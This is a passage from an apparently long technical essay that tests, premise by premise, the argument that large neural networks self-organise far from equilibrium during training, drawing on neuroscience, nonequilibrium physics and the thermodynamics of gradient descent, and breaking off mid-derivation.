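Brain scans of infants complicate both positions. Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, compared 475 infants with 30 adults born blind and 50 sighted adults. They measured how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together. For the secondary visual areas, the infants' pattern correlated at 0.72 with that of the blind adults and at 0.52 with that of the sighted adults. The close link between visual and prefrontal areas in blind adults may therefore be an early feature that sight normally weakens. This makes it less likely that blindness gives the region a new input, but leaves open whether the region performs a new computation. Blindness also seems to change the links themselves, which stay within one hemisphere more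 in blind adults than in either other group.

The parallel with neural networks is limited because a brain begins with an evolved plan, whereas a network begins with random weights and has few ready-made circuits to uncover. Makin and Krakauer's explanation therefore fits further training of a finished model better than it fits the original training run. In both cases, researchers need to check what the earlier network could already do.

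### An attempt to measure self-organisation

Xiao, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models*, tried to measure self-organisation from a network's weights. Their method, NeuroMFA, treats units as points and strong connections as short roads between them. A connection with weight w has length 1/|w|, so weights of 0.5 and −0.5 both give a length of 2, and a weight of 0.1 gives a length of 10. The distance between two units is

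d = (smallest total length of any path between them) + k⁵

where k is the number of connections on the path. Two units joined by a single connection of weight 0.5 are 2 + 1 = 3 apart. If two such connections in a row join them, the distance is 4 + 32 = 36.

The researchers then count how many units lie within a distance r of a given unit. If this number grows roughly as a power of r, the exponent describes how the unit's neighbours are spread out. Exponents vary across a network, and the researchers summarise them in a curve called a *multifractal spectrum*. The position of its peak, α₀, measures irregularity, so a lower α₀ means a more regular network. Its width, w, measures how varied the connection patterns are. The "degree of emergence" at training step t combines the two:

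E = [w(t) / w(0)] × log[α₀(0) / α₀(t)]

For example, if the width grows from 1 to 1.5 while α₀ falls from 2 to 1.6, E is 1.5 × log 1.25, or about 0.33 with natural logarithms. If α₀ does not change, E is zero no matter how much the width grows.

The researchers applied the method to Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many points in training. They used models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights and averaged the results over ten samples of 64 units per layer. In models with more than 100 million weights, α₀ fell until about step 35,000 of 143,000, then levelled off. It rose slightly in the smallest model. The width grew in models with up to 410 million weights, but in those with more than a billion it stopped growing at around step 35,000.

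E rose with scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. E and the scores climbed quickly until about step 15,000, more slowly until about step 40,000, and then flattened. In another experiment, the researchers trained BERT, an older language model, on data that was 80 per cent random noise, and both E and the model's abilities fell.

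These results show that the weights of larger models acquire a measurable pattern that smaller ones lack, but not that the pattern affects how the models process information. Many quantities in a network change quickly early in training and slowly later, so any two of them will correlate. The noise in the BERT experiment could affect the whole network at once, so the experiment cannot separate the pattern's effect from that of everything else that changed. Tian and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their brain scans, since regions can be active together without influencing each other.

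Some evidence also suggests that the link with ability is not general. Scores on two other tests fluctuated widely during Pythia's training, which Xiao, Ping and colleagues took as a sign that those tests were of limited use. ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, showed no clear multifractal structure, although networks of this type recognise images well.

Another problem is that distances can change when the computation does not. If someone doubles the weights and biases that produce an attention head's queries and halves those that produce its keys, every comparison between a query and a key gives the same result. The lengths of those connections change, but the network's output stays the same. The method also assumes that each layer connects only to the next, which ignores the residual stream.

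### Causal tests

To find out whether an organisation affects what a network does, researchers have to change it while leaving the rest of the network alone. They should first describe the organisation and predict which tasks depend on it, so that the results can prove them wrong. They should also examine a copy of the network from before the organisation appeared. If strengthening a circuit in that copy is enough to produce the new behaviour, the later network differs only in how much it uses that circuit.

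The next test is ablation, in both the earlier and the later copy of the network. Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment on deaf cats that shows why the comparison matters. Researchers cooled an area of auditory cortex that normally helps cats locate sounds, which temporarily switched it off. The deaf cats almost completely lost the ability to locate things they saw on the opposite side, while hearing cats were unaffected, so the area had gained a role in vision in the deaf cats. Cooling a visual area abolished the ability in both groups, so the auditory area had not replaced it. In a network, removing a new general organisation should harm performance on many different tasks in the later copy and do much less harm in the earlier one.

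A second ablation can show which parts took over a lost function. Two monkeys regained much of the use of a hand after researchers destroyed the hand region of the primary motor cortex. Inactivating the rest of the primary motor cortex did not bring the disability back, but damaging premotor regions did. Those regions had represented the hand before the injury. Researchers could likewise remove a circuit from a neural network, retrain the network until it recovers, and then remove the parts they suspect took over.

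Ablation shows that a part is needed, but not that it works as described. To test how it works, researchers can edit the part's contents. If OthelloGPT uses an internal board, changing one square from black to white should change the predicted moves to those legal on the altered board. If a network has a common store that serves many tasks, replacing an intermediate result in it should have the expected effect in every task.

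The most demanding test is to prevent the organisation from forming. After a small stroke, monkeys in one study recovered their dexterity while the brain's map of the hand expanded, but monkeys in another recovered it while the map shrank, so the expansion was not necessary. For NeuroMFA, researchers could train a second copy of a model on the same data with a penalty that keeps α₀ near its starting value. If that copy learned just as well, the fall in α₀ would be a by-product. If it learned worse, the penalty itself might be the cause, so researchers would also need to train a third copy with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property of the weights.

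## The argument from self-organisation, premise by premise

Causal tests are useful once someone suspects that a network has a particular organisation. The physics of self-organisation might give a reason to expect a new organisation before anyone looks inside the network. The argument below is reconstructed from ideas that several writers have expressed separately. In it, an *open* system is one that exchanges energy, matter or, by analogy, data with its surroundings.

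1. Open systems with many nonlinearly interacting parts can form new order without a plan when something drives them far from equilibrium.
2. A large neural network in training is such a system.
3. The order that formed in a network would be a new way of processing information, not just a pattern.
4. Greater size makes such order likelier, perhaps past a threshold.
5. Therefore, large self-learning networks may reorganise their processing in ways that nobody planned.

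### Earlier versions of the idea

*Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (Hillis, 1988) gives a clear early statement of the argument. Daniel Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 processors, began with snowflakes and whirlpools, whose shapes follow from simple rules for water molecules. If intelligence arose from neurons in the same way, an engineer could simply connect enough artificial neurons, and past some critical mass the network would "spontaneously begin to think".

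Hillis found this idea seductive because it suggests that people could build intelligence without understanding it. But he objected that emergence doesn't explain how to construct such a network or why it would work. He contrasted it with a fluid simulation in which identical particles move at one speed along a hexagonal grid and collide. The simulation produces realistic whirlpools, even though real molecules behave differently, because physicists knew which features of a fluid to keep, such as the conservation of energy, and which to leave out. Hillis thought that anyone building an emergent intelligence would need at least some principles of this kind. He also guessed that the emergent part would not be intelligent by itself and that people would have to teach it human knowledge.

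Other writers have proposed similar ideas about brains. *Spontaneous Origin of Topological Complexity in Self-Organizing Neural Networks* (1996) suggests that biological neural networks could spontaneously become capable of sophisticated computation. *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997) looks for the origin of symbolic thought in the dynamics of groups of cortical neurons. Neither idea automatically applies to artificial networks, which have no evolved plan to start from.

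### What "can" supports

Even critics accept that order can form far from equilibrium. *Broken Symmetry, Emergent Properties, Dissipative Structures, Life* (Anderson and Stein, 1981; final version 1987) gives convection and turbulence as examples. But this means only that some driven systems form order, and a particular one may not, just as some metals are liquid at room temperature but tungsten is solid.

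Driven systems differ just as much. Shalizi's notebook page *Dissipative structures* (1997) cites the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reagent, a chemical mixture famous for its travelling waves of colour and a standard example of self-organisation. According to the biologist Arthur Winfree, the mixture is perfectly stable in its uniform state, although a disturbance can set off the waves.

If training does drive a network far from equilibrium, it follows only that this condition does not rule out a reorganisation, so the "may" in the conclusion does not indicate how likely one is. The argument is still a good answer to anyone who thinks that order always needs a planner, but predicting a reorganisation would require a law stating which driven systems form order, and of what kind.

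### The search for a general law

Physicists have no such law, according to a 2023 review by Rupe and Crutchfield, *On Principles of Emergent Organization*. They can calculate the first threshold for a particular system by writing down its equations, increasing the driving relative to the dissipation, and finding which small disturbance starts to grow. This method depends on knowing the mechanism, though. Lord Rayleigh tried to explain Henri Bénard's original experiments by buoyancy, but his calculated threshold did not match the measurements. Bénard had used fluid with an open surface, and researchers showed much later that surface tension was the main cause of convection in open layers. Buoyancy does drive convection between two plates, so similar patterns can have different causes and thresholds.

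Further from equilibrium, the patterned state may itself become unstable, and no general theory predicts what will replace it. Prigogine tried to supply one using a stability criterion based on entropy. Rupe and Crutchfield call this a failed theory, because in several worked cases the criterion contradicts the established analysis of the equations. *Revisiting the Glansdorff-Prigogine criterion for stability within irreversible thermodynamics* (2014) likewise concludes that stable systems far from equilibrium need not satisfy it. The term "dissipative structure" is still usable as a name, without a predictive theory behind it.

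Anderson and Stein went further and doubted that driven systems are nearly as stable as ordinary solids. Pushing one end of a steel bar moves the other, even though each atom acts only on its neighbours. They knew of no driven system with this kind of rigidity. As heating increases, convection tends to pass from steady rolls to oscillations and then to chaos. A laser can produce a single clean wave, but only if an engineer places its mirrors carefully, and natural lasers in space don't seem to produce one. This doubt seems too strong for laboratory convection, whose rolls can be steady, though Anderson and Stein would attribute that steadiness to the walls of the vessel. Their point also applies to a network, because its builders fix the layers and connections in which any order must form.

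Another difficulty arises in systems with several possible states, where the *relative stability* of two states determines which one the system occupies more of the time. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that heat and entropy alone cannot determine relative stability when a system is far from equilibrium. In *Heat bounds and the blowtorch theorem*, Maes and Netočný (2012) turned his argument into an exact theorem, which a ring of three sites can illustrate.

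Suppose a particle jumps between three sites in a ring, and a constant drive makes the rate of each clockwise jump four times the rate of its reverse. If all three links are equally fast, the particle spends a third of its time at each site. If the link from site 1 to site 2 is made a hundred times slower in both directions, each jump still releases the same heat, but the particle spends about 75 per cent of its time at site 1 because it rarely crosses the slow link. If the link from site 3 to site 1 is slowed instead, the particle spends only about 6 per cent of its time at site 1. At equilibrium, with no net push around the ring, slowing a link would not change the share of time spent at each site.

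Noise also influences driven systems more strongly than systems at equilibrium, as Landauer noted in *Stability in the dissipative steady state* (1978). His later chapter *Role of Relative Stability in Self-Repair and Self-Maintenance* extends the point to devices that store information in one of several driven states. Knowing that a system is far from equilibrium therefore helps little in predicting its state without details of how it moves between states.

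### The dispute over maximum entropy production

Some physicists think a general law does exist. Under the principle of *maximum entropy production*, a driven system tends towards the state that produces entropy fastest. Calculations based on it have roughly reproduced the temperature distribution of the Earth's atmosphere. *Entropy production selects nonequilibrium states in multistable systems* (2017) reports that the principle holds in a simple chemical system with two stable states.

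Critics point to a much simpler system, a metal rod with one hot end and one cold end. Let the ends be at 400 and 100 kelvin and let the rod conduct equally well throughout. The temperature then falls in a straight line and is 250 kelvin in the middle. Rupe and Crutchfield show that the only profile at which entropy production has an extremum is an exponential curve:

T(x) = T_hot × (T_cold / T_hot)^(x/L)

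where x is the distance from the hot end and L the length of the rod. It gives 200 kelvin in the middle. This curve is in fact a minimum, and the real rod produces about 17 per cent more entropy. There is no maximum, because a profile with more and more ripples would produce ever more.

The rod is a counterexample to any principle that covers all imaginable profiles. But *Classification and discussion of macroscopic entropy production principles* describes the far-from-equilibrium version as a rule for choosing among a few steady states, such as conduction and convection. The rod has only one steady state, so it cannot test that version. Landauer's argument is harder to avoid because it concerns the choice between states. The theory behind the principle is also in dispute. *Comment on an information theoretic approach* (2010) identifies a fundamental problem in an influential derivation from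 2003.

The most recent evidence for the law of maximum entropy production comes from Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*. They suspended tiny silver particles in alcohol and applied a high voltage between two electrodes 6 millimetres apart. The particles assembled into conducting chains, which produced entropy by heating up. When the researchers connected two such samples in parallel, usually only one formed a lasting bundle of chains, while entropy production in the other fell almost to zero. Han and colleagues take this as support for the law, but acknowledge that the law is not widely accepted.

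Ordinary circuit theory offers a simpler explanation. Samples connected in parallel have the same voltage across them, so when one starts to conduct well, the voltage across both falls and the other no longer has enough to build chains. Han and colleagues themselves propose this mechanism as the cause of the selection that the law describes. But if the mechanism already predicts the outcome, the outcome is weak evidence for a further law. Rupe and Crutchfield make the same criticism of entropy principles in general, arguing that any correct answer from such a principle already follows from the equations of motion.

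The experiment also shows why such a principle must specify which system's entropy it covers. Suppose a 100-volt source feeds one sample through a fixed 100-ohm resistor. As chains form, the sample's resistance falls.

| Resistance of the sample | Heat produced in the sample | Heat produced in the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ohms | 8.3 watts | 9.1 watts |
| 100 ohms | 25 watts | 50 watts |
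| 10 ohms | 8.3 watts | 90.9 watts |

Heat production in the sample peaks at 100 ohms, but in the whole circuit it keeps rising towards 100 watts. In the experiments the chains kept developing past the sample's peak, as a principle about the whole circuit would predict. A principle about the sample would predict that they stop there.

### How the parts are connected

Having many interacting parts is not enough for large-scale order either. In *Topological constraints on self-organisation in locally interacting systems*, Sacco, Sakthivadivel and Levin (2025) worked out which patterns of connection allow order to extend across a whole system. They start with an ordered system, introduce a break between two regions that follow different patterns, and calculate the change in *free energy*:

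ΔF = ΔE − TΔS

ΔE is the energy needed to create the break, T is the temperature, and ΔS is the entropy gained, which grows with the number of ways the break could occur. If ΔF is negative, breaks tend to form by themselves and the order does not last.

In a chain whose parts interact only over a limited distance, a break adds a limited amount of energy, but a longer chain has more places where a break can occur. With two possible patterns and L parts, ΔS is the natural logarithm of L − 1. If a break adds 10 units of energy and T is 1, breaks become favourable once the chain has more than about 22,000 parts. On a flat grid, a break is a boundary line, and both the energy it adds and its entropy grow with its length. At a low enough temperature, the added energy outweighs the effect of the entropy, so order can persist in a grid of any size. Systems made of tightly linked groups can have order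 within each group while the groups differ from one another.

Sacco and colleagues apply the chain result to language models by treating the generated text as the chain, since each token depends on a limited window of earlier ones. They conclude that a model cannot keep to one pattern indefinitely. Their conclusion is about the text a model produces, not the organisation that forms during training. The text may also have to be very long before the pattern breaks, because a wider window can raise the energy a break requires. If a break requires 1,000 units of energy at the same temperature, the text would need about e¹⁰⁰⁰ tokens before a break became likely, far more than anyone could ever generate.

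Their calculation assumes thermal equilibrium and fixed connections, so it does not show what training can do. It does count against a general rule that greater size favours order, because a longer chain is harder to keep ordered. Size has the opposite effect in a layer of water, which starts to convect at a smaller temperature difference when it is deeper. Only measurements on neural networks of different sizes can show whether size helps or hinders order in them. Hillis estimated that an intelligent machine would need to store about a billion bits, give or take a factor of 100. Even at one bit per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would store sixteen times the top of that range, but this does not show how its weights are organised.

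### From order to useful processing

Even if training does produce some large-scale order, that order could be useless. For example, every attention head in a layer might attend only to the first word of the text, which would be very orderly but would stop the layer from using any other word. Convection rolls are also orderly, and they transport heat without computing anything. The claim that new order in a network would be a new way of processing information therefore needs separate support.

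Anderson and Stein faced a similar problem in a computer model of the origin of life. Their simulated "soup" contained two kinds of molecule, A and B, which joined into chains. They wanted a process that would select particular irregular sequences from the enormous number possible. They were not interested in a soup full of ABABAB chains, since such a regular sequence contains almost no information, or in a soup of irregular chains with no predominant pattern.

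David Krakauer (2023), in *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity*, distinguishes two steps. First, a system loses some of its symmetry, as when a uniform fluid divides into rising and sinking regions, which makes new states available. Then selection over time puts some of those states to use in doing work or storing information. The kind of physics that explains convection covers only the first step.

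In a neural network, the loss is the obvious candidate for the second. Any useful organisation that forms might instead be explained by training, which favours whatever reduces errors on the data, with thermodynamics adding nothing. Hillis gave an example in which he simulated the evolution of programs that sorted numbers by comparing and exchanging them. Programs that sorted more accurately and efficiently were more likely to survive and combine with others, with occasional random mutations. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands contained very efficient programs, and Hillis could not explain in detail how they worked. He had planned the test but not these solutions, and he needed no theory of systems far from equilibrium to get them.

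Gradient descent has no breeding population, but people likewise choose its measure of success. The rival explanation also accounts for why a network's organisation suits its data, which the argument from physics leaves open. Training a model on scrambled text uses about as much electricity as training one on ordinary text, but only the second model can learn grammar from word order. The amount of energy flowing through the computer cannot explain that difference.

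Defenders of self-organisation can reply that selection works only on forms that the dynamics can produce. Hillis's test, for example, could not favour a program that never arose. Biologists have had a similar argument, which *The Evolving Mind* (1993) describes as largely a difference of emphasis. Strict Darwinists accept that organisms organise themselves, and theorists of self-organisation accept that selection sometimes just reinforces the better trait. They disagree about how often each process is the main explanation.

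The equation for convection rolls, with the constant push of 0.01 added, shows that the reply applies to gradient descent. Its loss, V, then has two valleys, about 0.021 deep on the positive side and about 0.011 deep on the negative side. A start at −0.1 ends in the shallower valley because every small step downhill leads that way, so comparing the depths alone would give the wrong prediction. In a real network, the initial weights, the learning rate and the order of the examples might similarly affect which of several workable organisations forms.

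This is a reason to study how training moves through possible networks, but it does not restore the argument from thermodynamics, because the slope and the starting point fully explain the result in the example without entropy. A better third premise would be that some new way of processing information would lower the loss and that training can reach it by small steps from its starting point.

Researchers can test how much the training path matters by training several networks with the same design, loss and data but different initial weights and learning rates. If the networks reach equally low losses with different organisations, the path helped determine which organisation each one developed. If they all develop the same organisation, the better explanation is what they share, which includes the design as well as the loss and the data.

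## Whether training is a far-from-equilibrium process

The argument's second premise is that a network in training is an open system driven far from equilibrium. This could describe either the computer that does the training or the way the weights change, and we can learn little about the weights from evidence about the computer.

### The chips and the weights

A processor turns electricity into heat whatever it computes, so it is far from equilibrium whenever it is switched on, as a kettle is. Very little of the heat has to do with learning. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. *Dissipative Learning* (Caraffa, 2026) puts the minimum for one training step at about 10⁻¹² joules for a network with 300 million weights. A processor drawing 500 watts releases that much heat in about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds.

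The learned organisation doesn't depend on the flow of electricity either. Díaz Cisternas (2026) points out in *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* that someone can pause a digital simulation, save it, switch the machine off and resume days later as if no time had passed. Living neural tissue can't do this, because it uses up and rebuilds its own parts as it works. Engineers can likewise save a training run and continue it on other machines, but nobody can pause and resume convection rolls this way.

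So only the motion of the weights could support the premise. Training moves a point that has one coordinate for each weight. If the network has two weights, the point is on a sheet of paper, and if it has a trillion, the point is in a space with a trillion dimensions.

### Detailed balance

Motion of this kind is in equilibrium when the flow between any two states is equal in both directions, a condition physicists call *detailed balance*. For example, the populations of three towns, A, B and C, stay constant if 100 people a day move from each town to each of the others. They also stay constant if 100 people a day move from A to B, 100 from B to C and 100 from C to A. The traffic cancels out on every road only in the first case. Physicists call a net flow like the one in the second case a *probability current*. A film of the first case would look the same played backwards, but a film of the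 second would show people circulating in the opposite direction.

If thousands of copies of one network are trained on the same data, each in a different random order, their weights form a cloud of points, which may eventually stop changing shape. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, explain that once it does, either there is no net flow of copies anywhere, which is equilibrium, or the flow goes round in loops, because in a steady cloud it has nowhere to begin or end.

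Before the cloud settles, there is also a net flow downhill as the copies learn. This makes training out of equilibrium in the same sense as a cooling cup of coffee, in which no new order forms. For the premise to hold, something must keep the weights from settling, as heating does for the water.

### How random batches break the balance

Randomness in the data could keep training out of equilibrium. Each update uses only a batch of examples, so its gradient differs by a random amount from the gradient for the whole dataset. According to Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, small training steps would lead to an ordinary equilibrium if this noise were equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the weights. The noise would then act as a temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Real batch noise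 is uneven, because gradients from different examples vary much more for some weights than for others.

Two weights are enough to show the consequence. Let the loss be

L = (x² + y²)/2 + cxy

where c measures how strongly the best value of one weight depends on the other. Suppose that noise jostles x with temperature T₁ and y with temperature T₂. With small steps, the point (x, y) then circles the minimum and sweeps out area at an average rate of c(T₂ − T₁)/2. If c is 0.5 and the temperatures are 1 and 3, the rate is 0.5 units of area per unit of time. It is zero if the temperatures are equal or if c is zero, much as heat flows between two bodies only if their temperatures differ and something connects them.

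Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, argued early on that real networks move in such loops. In the small networks they examined, batch noise occupied only about 1 per cent of the directions in weight space. They proved, under certain assumptions, that the most likely paths in that case are closed loops. To look for loops, they trained a small network on images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data and recorded the weights after each pass. The changes in the weights had distinct slow components, and the weights stayed correlated over long periods. Fast and slow changes would have been equally prominent if the weights had only been jittering around a minimum.

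Loops would produce this pattern, but so would a slow drift along a flat valley in the loss. The proof also assumes that training reaches a single steady state, and Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that people normally train networks for only a few passes through the data. In their most striking example, the point circles a saddle, the low point on the ridge between two valleys, but they added the rotating force to the equations themselves.

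Uneven noise does not always cause loops, either. Itin (2026) derived an exact condition for a bowl-shaped loss with Gaussian noise in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*. Detailed balance holds whenever the main directions of the noise line up with those of the loss's curvature, after an adjustment for different step sizes. Noise that is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply therefore causes no loops, however uneven it is. Huang and Deng describe batch noise as roughly following the curvature in many large networks, but warn that this can be a poor approximation.

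Itin's simulations agree with the condition. In a model with two connected groups of weights, the current was within 2 per cent of the prediction when one group's noise temperature was 4.2 times the other's, and about a hundred times smaller when the temperatures were nearly equal. In small networks trained to imitate another network, the current was usually too weak to distinguish from sampling error. Where Itin could detect it, it was one or two thousandths of the size of the ordinary correlations between successive states. Yet in every run that used averaged gradients, a separate measure of the difference between forward and backward motion was at least 13 standard errors from zero, so training can be irreversible with hardly any circulation.

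### Why a finite step cannot be undone

Even without noise, gradient descent is irreversible because its steps have a finite size. Each step uses the slope at its starting point, although the slope changes along the way.

In the earlier example of a network with a single weight w, whose loss is (2w − 3)², one step with a learning rate of 0.05 leads from 0.5 to 0.9. If the slope could be updated continuously over the same time, the weight would reach only 0.83. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, use a known method from numerical analysis to describe this difference. For small steps, the difference is half the squared learning rate times the curvature times the gradient. An extra term in the loss would have the same effect, so training behaves as if the loss were

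L_eff = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

where η is the learning rate and ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squared slopes for all the weights. In the example, continuous motion down this effective loss leads to 0.88, much closer to the real step.

Ziyin and colleagues' main result is that the extra term also measures irreversibility. They proved that four measures all equal (η/4)‖∇L‖² when the learning rate is small. One compares a real step with continuous motion, as above. Another compares a full step with two half-steps. A third compares the starting point with the point reached by taking a step forward and then a step back that uses the slope at the new position. In the example, the two steps lead from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.66, which is 0.16 from the starting point.

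The fourth measure is *entropy production*, which compares the probability of a path with the probability of the same path in reverse. Ordinary gradient descent usually cannot retrace its path, which would make the result infinite, so the researchers add a tiny amount of artificial noise and rescale the result. This entropy describes the path of the weights, not the heat from the processors. The table gives all four measures for the one-weight network at w = 0.5, converted to the same scale.

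| What is compared | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| A step and continuous motion | 0.70 | 0.079 |
| A step and two half-steps | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| The start and the result of a step forward and back | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| A path and its reverse (entropy production) | 0.51 | 0.077 |
| Value of (η/4)‖∇L‖² | 0.80 | 0.080 |

The measures differ noticeably at the higher learning rate and nearly agree at the lower one. Ziyin and colleagues found the same pattern in their numerical test, which also used a bowl-shaped loss. Their proof assumes that the slope changes smoothly. In networks whose units output zero when their summed input is negative, the slope can change abruptly, and Itin found that these abrupt changes add further effects.

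### A preference for quiet solutions

The extra term matters most when several solutions have the same loss. At a minimum, the gradients for individual examples can be large and still cancel out on average. Suppose that a network trains on one example at a time with a learning rate of 0.1, and that two solutions have equal loss. At one of them the gradient for each example has size 1, and at the other it has size 0.1. The penalties are

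0.1/4 × 1² = 0.025 and 0.1/4 × 0.1² = 0.00025

Training therefore tends to drift towards the second solution if a path of low loss connects the two. Larger batches weaken this tendency because more of the gradients cancel within each batch. With batches of 100 independently chosen examples, the penalty at the first solution also falls to about 0.00025.

Entropy production is proportional to the same squared gradient, so training favours paths that produce entropy slowly. This is the opposite of the principle of maximum entropy production but does not contradict it, because that principle is about physical entropy.

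Ziyin and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer transformer that learned to reverse sequences of 16 tokens. They replaced 5 per cent of the target tokens at random so that the examples would always be slightly inconsistent. After 1,000 steps, they multiplied the learning rate by five, divided it by five or left it unchanged, then trained for another 1,000 steps. They measured the squared size of each update divided by the learning rate, averaged over three runs. This number was lower at the higher learning rate. In a linear model, a higher learning rate raised it, as standard theory predicts. The transformer can move to a less noisy solution because it has many solutions, while the linear model has only one minimum.

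The result fits the theory but has other possible explanations. Because the ratio divides by the learning rate, the updates themselves still grew if the ratio fell by less than a factor of five. The transformer may also have been learning when the rate changed, so the faster run could have had smaller updates because it was further along. A comparison at equal loss would help rule this out. The researchers also used Adam, a training method that rescales the update for each weight, and the theory covers Adam only under an extra condition. In their review, Huang and Deng caution that the preference for flatter or simpler solutions under random label changes depends on the model and is not a universal thermodynamic law.

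### What this means for the argument

Training is a non-equilibrium process, so this part of the second premise is sound. But Ziyin and colleagues found a tendency towards stability. Stronger heating destabilises a still layer of water, but a higher learning rate, the closest equivalent in training, strengthens the pull towards solutions where updates are small. Very high learning rates do make training unstable, but then the loss may just grow, as it did when the one-weight network overshot.

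Liu and Wang give a more favourable account. They studied small networks learning to recognise handwritten digits and found that, within about 100 updates, the activity of many units became strongly correlated. In the smaller networks, this group then shrank. They describe the change as self-organisation and attribute it to probability currents in the space of weights.

Their measurements do not establish that cause. They calculated how fast the distributions of individual weights and losses were shifting. These rates are high whenever a network learns quickly, so they cannot distinguish a circulating current from ordinary downhill motion. The transition also faded in larger networks, which had weaker flows late in training. If this held for language models, it would count against the premise that larger networks are more likely to develop new order.

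### Room for symmetry breaking

A preference for quiet solutions still leaves one way for unplanned differences to form. A *symmetry* of a network is a change to its weights that leaves all its outputs the same. For example, two units in a layer can swap all their connections, and in some networks the weights into and out of a unit can all change sign. Ziyin and colleagues proved that the extra term in the effective loss respects symmetries of this kind, so it penalises mirror-image solutions equally. If the symmetric state is unstable, a small disturbance determines which of these solutions the network moves towards. Physicists call this *spontaneous symmetry breaking*.

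A network with two weights, x and y, shows how this works. An input of 1 passes through both weights, so the output is xy. If the right answer is a and the loss is (xy − a)²/2, two weights that start out equal remain equal and follow

dx/dt = ax − x³

when the steps are small. This is exactly the threshold equation for convection rolls, with the right answer a in place of the heating. When a is 0.25, both weights therefore end at 0.5 or both at −0.5, and the output is 0.25 either way. Chance settles the sign, but the sign makes no difference to what the network computes. The useful change is the departure from zero, and the data cause it.

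Noise can prevent this departure. Suppose the right answer is 2.75 for half the examples and −2.25 for the other half, which still averages 0.25, and the network sees one random example at a time. Near zero, each update multiplies both weights by 1 plus the learning rate times the answer. With a learning rate of 0.01, the factors are 1.0275 and 0.9775. Their product is slightly more than 1, so the weights tend to grow and end up fluctuating around 0.5 or −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the factors are 1.275 and 0.775. Their product is about 0.988, so the weights tend to shrink back to zero, which means the stronger driving removes the new order instead of creating it.

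With other symmetries, the outcome depends less on chance. Multiplying weights of 5 and 0.05 also gives an output of 0.25, but for an error of 1 on a single example, their squared gradient is about 25, compared with 0.5 for two weights of 0.5. The penalty on squared gradients therefore favours equal weights. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) showed that batch noise pushes training towards balanced solutions whenever a loss has this kind of rescaling symmetry.

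In larger networks, two units with identical connections receive identical gradients and stay identical, but a small difference between them can grow until they compute different things. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, observed this in a small network trained to imitate another. Its units started out nearly identical, and the loss fell rapidly when pairs of them separated. This timing doesn't show that the separation was a separate cause of the falls, since it may be the form that learning takes in such a network.

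Strong batch noise, however, favours solutions in which units are identical, and so does *weight decay*, a common rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues conjecture that a layer trained with weight decay can hold only a limited number of distinct units, however wide it is, and they proved a special case. If the conjecture is right, widening a layer would eventually stop producing new specialists. Even when two units do take on different jobs, they form at most a new circuit, not a new general organisation.

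### Is a network in training a dissipative structure?

Caraffa makes the stronger claim that networks in training satisfy all four of Prigogine's conditions for a dissipative structure: openness, distance from equilibrium, nonlinearity and dissipation. Caraffa reasonably attributes the openness to the batches of data and the nonlinearity to the network's activation functions and attention.

The other two are weaker. Caraffa counts a network as far from equilibrium because its weights are structured and not random, but a salt crystal is also highly structured and can be at equilibrium. Being far from equilibrium depends on a continuing flow. A file of trained weights on a disk has no such flow, yet it is just as structured as the network was at the end of training.

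Caraffa's examples of dissipation in training are weight decay and *dropout*, which switches off random units. Caraffa says they remove information, as the water layer gives off heat to the colder plate. But the weights in the two-weight network move away from zero without weight decay or dropout, so the network's order does not depend on this kind of dissipation. Caraffa also denies suggesting that learning systems really "are" dissipative structures, and presents the framework as a way of thinking about learning, without experiments on its performance.

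The comparison fails most clearly when the flow stops. Convection cells collapse, but when the data stop, a network normally receives no more updates and its weights stay as they are. In this respect a trained network resembles the salt crystal more than the convection cells. Caraffa writes of both the cells and two methods for training image networks, "Remove the flux, and structure collapses." But Caraffa's own framework includes a class of problems, such as image classification, in which beliefs can "crystallize" into a stable state.

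If weight decay continued without data, the weights would shrink towards zero. Caraffa says that a decay setting of 0.05 removes 5 per cent of each weight per step, which would halve the weights in about 14 steps. In the version of the rule that Itin describes, however, the learning rate multiplies this setting. With a learning rate of 0.001, each weight shrinks by 0.005 per cent per step, and halving the weights takes nearly 14,000 steps. A network that kept learning during use while old information continually faded would be closer to a dissipative structure, because it would need a constant supply of data to preserve what it had learned.

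## Abrupt changes during training and with growing size

Neural networks gain some abilities suddenly. A network can fail a task for thousands of updates and then master it within a few hundred. A large model also sometimes passes a test that every smaller one failed. These jumps resemble the threshold at which a heated fluid starts to circulate. The jumps between sizes matter most for the argument's fourth premise, that greater size makes new order more likely.

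However, a curve can rise steeply for several reasons. The network may change quickly at some point in training, a larger model may be able to do something that a smaller one cannot, or the test may give no credit for answers that are nearly right. Each explanation needs its own evidence. For example, a circuit that forms within a few hundred updates may form just as quickly in a small model.

### A sudden rise from steady learning

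Take the two-weight network again, with weights a and b and a right answer equal to its input. For an input of 1, the loss is

L = ½(1 − ab)²

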